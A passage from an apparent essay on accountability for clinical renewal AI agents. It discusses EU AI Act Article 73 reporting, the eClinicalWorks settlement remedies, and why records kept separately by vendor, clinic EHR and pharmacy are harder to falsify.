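Short deadlines produce false alarms and incomplete notices. They can also prompt a vendor to repair the software at once and destroy the evidence. Article 73 of the EU AI Act therefore requires the vendor of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The vendor of a renewal agent could comply by switching the agent off and saving a copy, though some renewals would then be late.

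The eClinicalWorks settlement combined several of these remedies. For five years, the company had to pay an independent organization to assess its quality controls and report to HHS's inspector general twice a year. It also had to notify customers promptly of safety problems, publish a full list of them, and let customers move their data to another vendor without charge. These terms were proportionate for a large company settling allegations of fraud. A startup selling its first agent probably could not afford the independent organization, but it could publish a list of safety problems.

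### When separate records help

Dividing the record also makes it harder to falsify. If the vendor held all six records, one dishonest engineer could alter them to match. When the records are divided, investigators can check a false dose in the agent log against the EHR and pharmacy records, which are kept by staff who have no reason to protect the vendor. Many of the obstacles above come from this independence, and a single central log would remove the independence along with the delay.

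The advantage depends on each party recording what it observed itself. If the clinic's EHR fills in the dose from a summary that the vendor sends later, its entry will agree with the agent log whether or not the log is right. Both records must also include the disputed fact, here the dose. And each party must commit to its record before it knows what the dispute will be about, or whichever party produces its log second can make it match the first.

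The parties' interests must also differ, which is not always the case. When the inspector general criticized Cerner for failing to warn VA, VA's deputy secretary replied that Cerner and VA had developed the queue together. The inspector general found it troubling that this reply appeared to absolve the company. VA's leaders had chosen the system and had to defend it before Congress, so on this question their interests were close to the vendor's. A clinic that has promoted its renewal agent to patients, or agreed to cover the vendor's losses, could be in a similar position. The clinic and the vendor might both prefer to settle confidentially with the lisinopril patient's family, and then neither would have a reason to give the board its half of the record.
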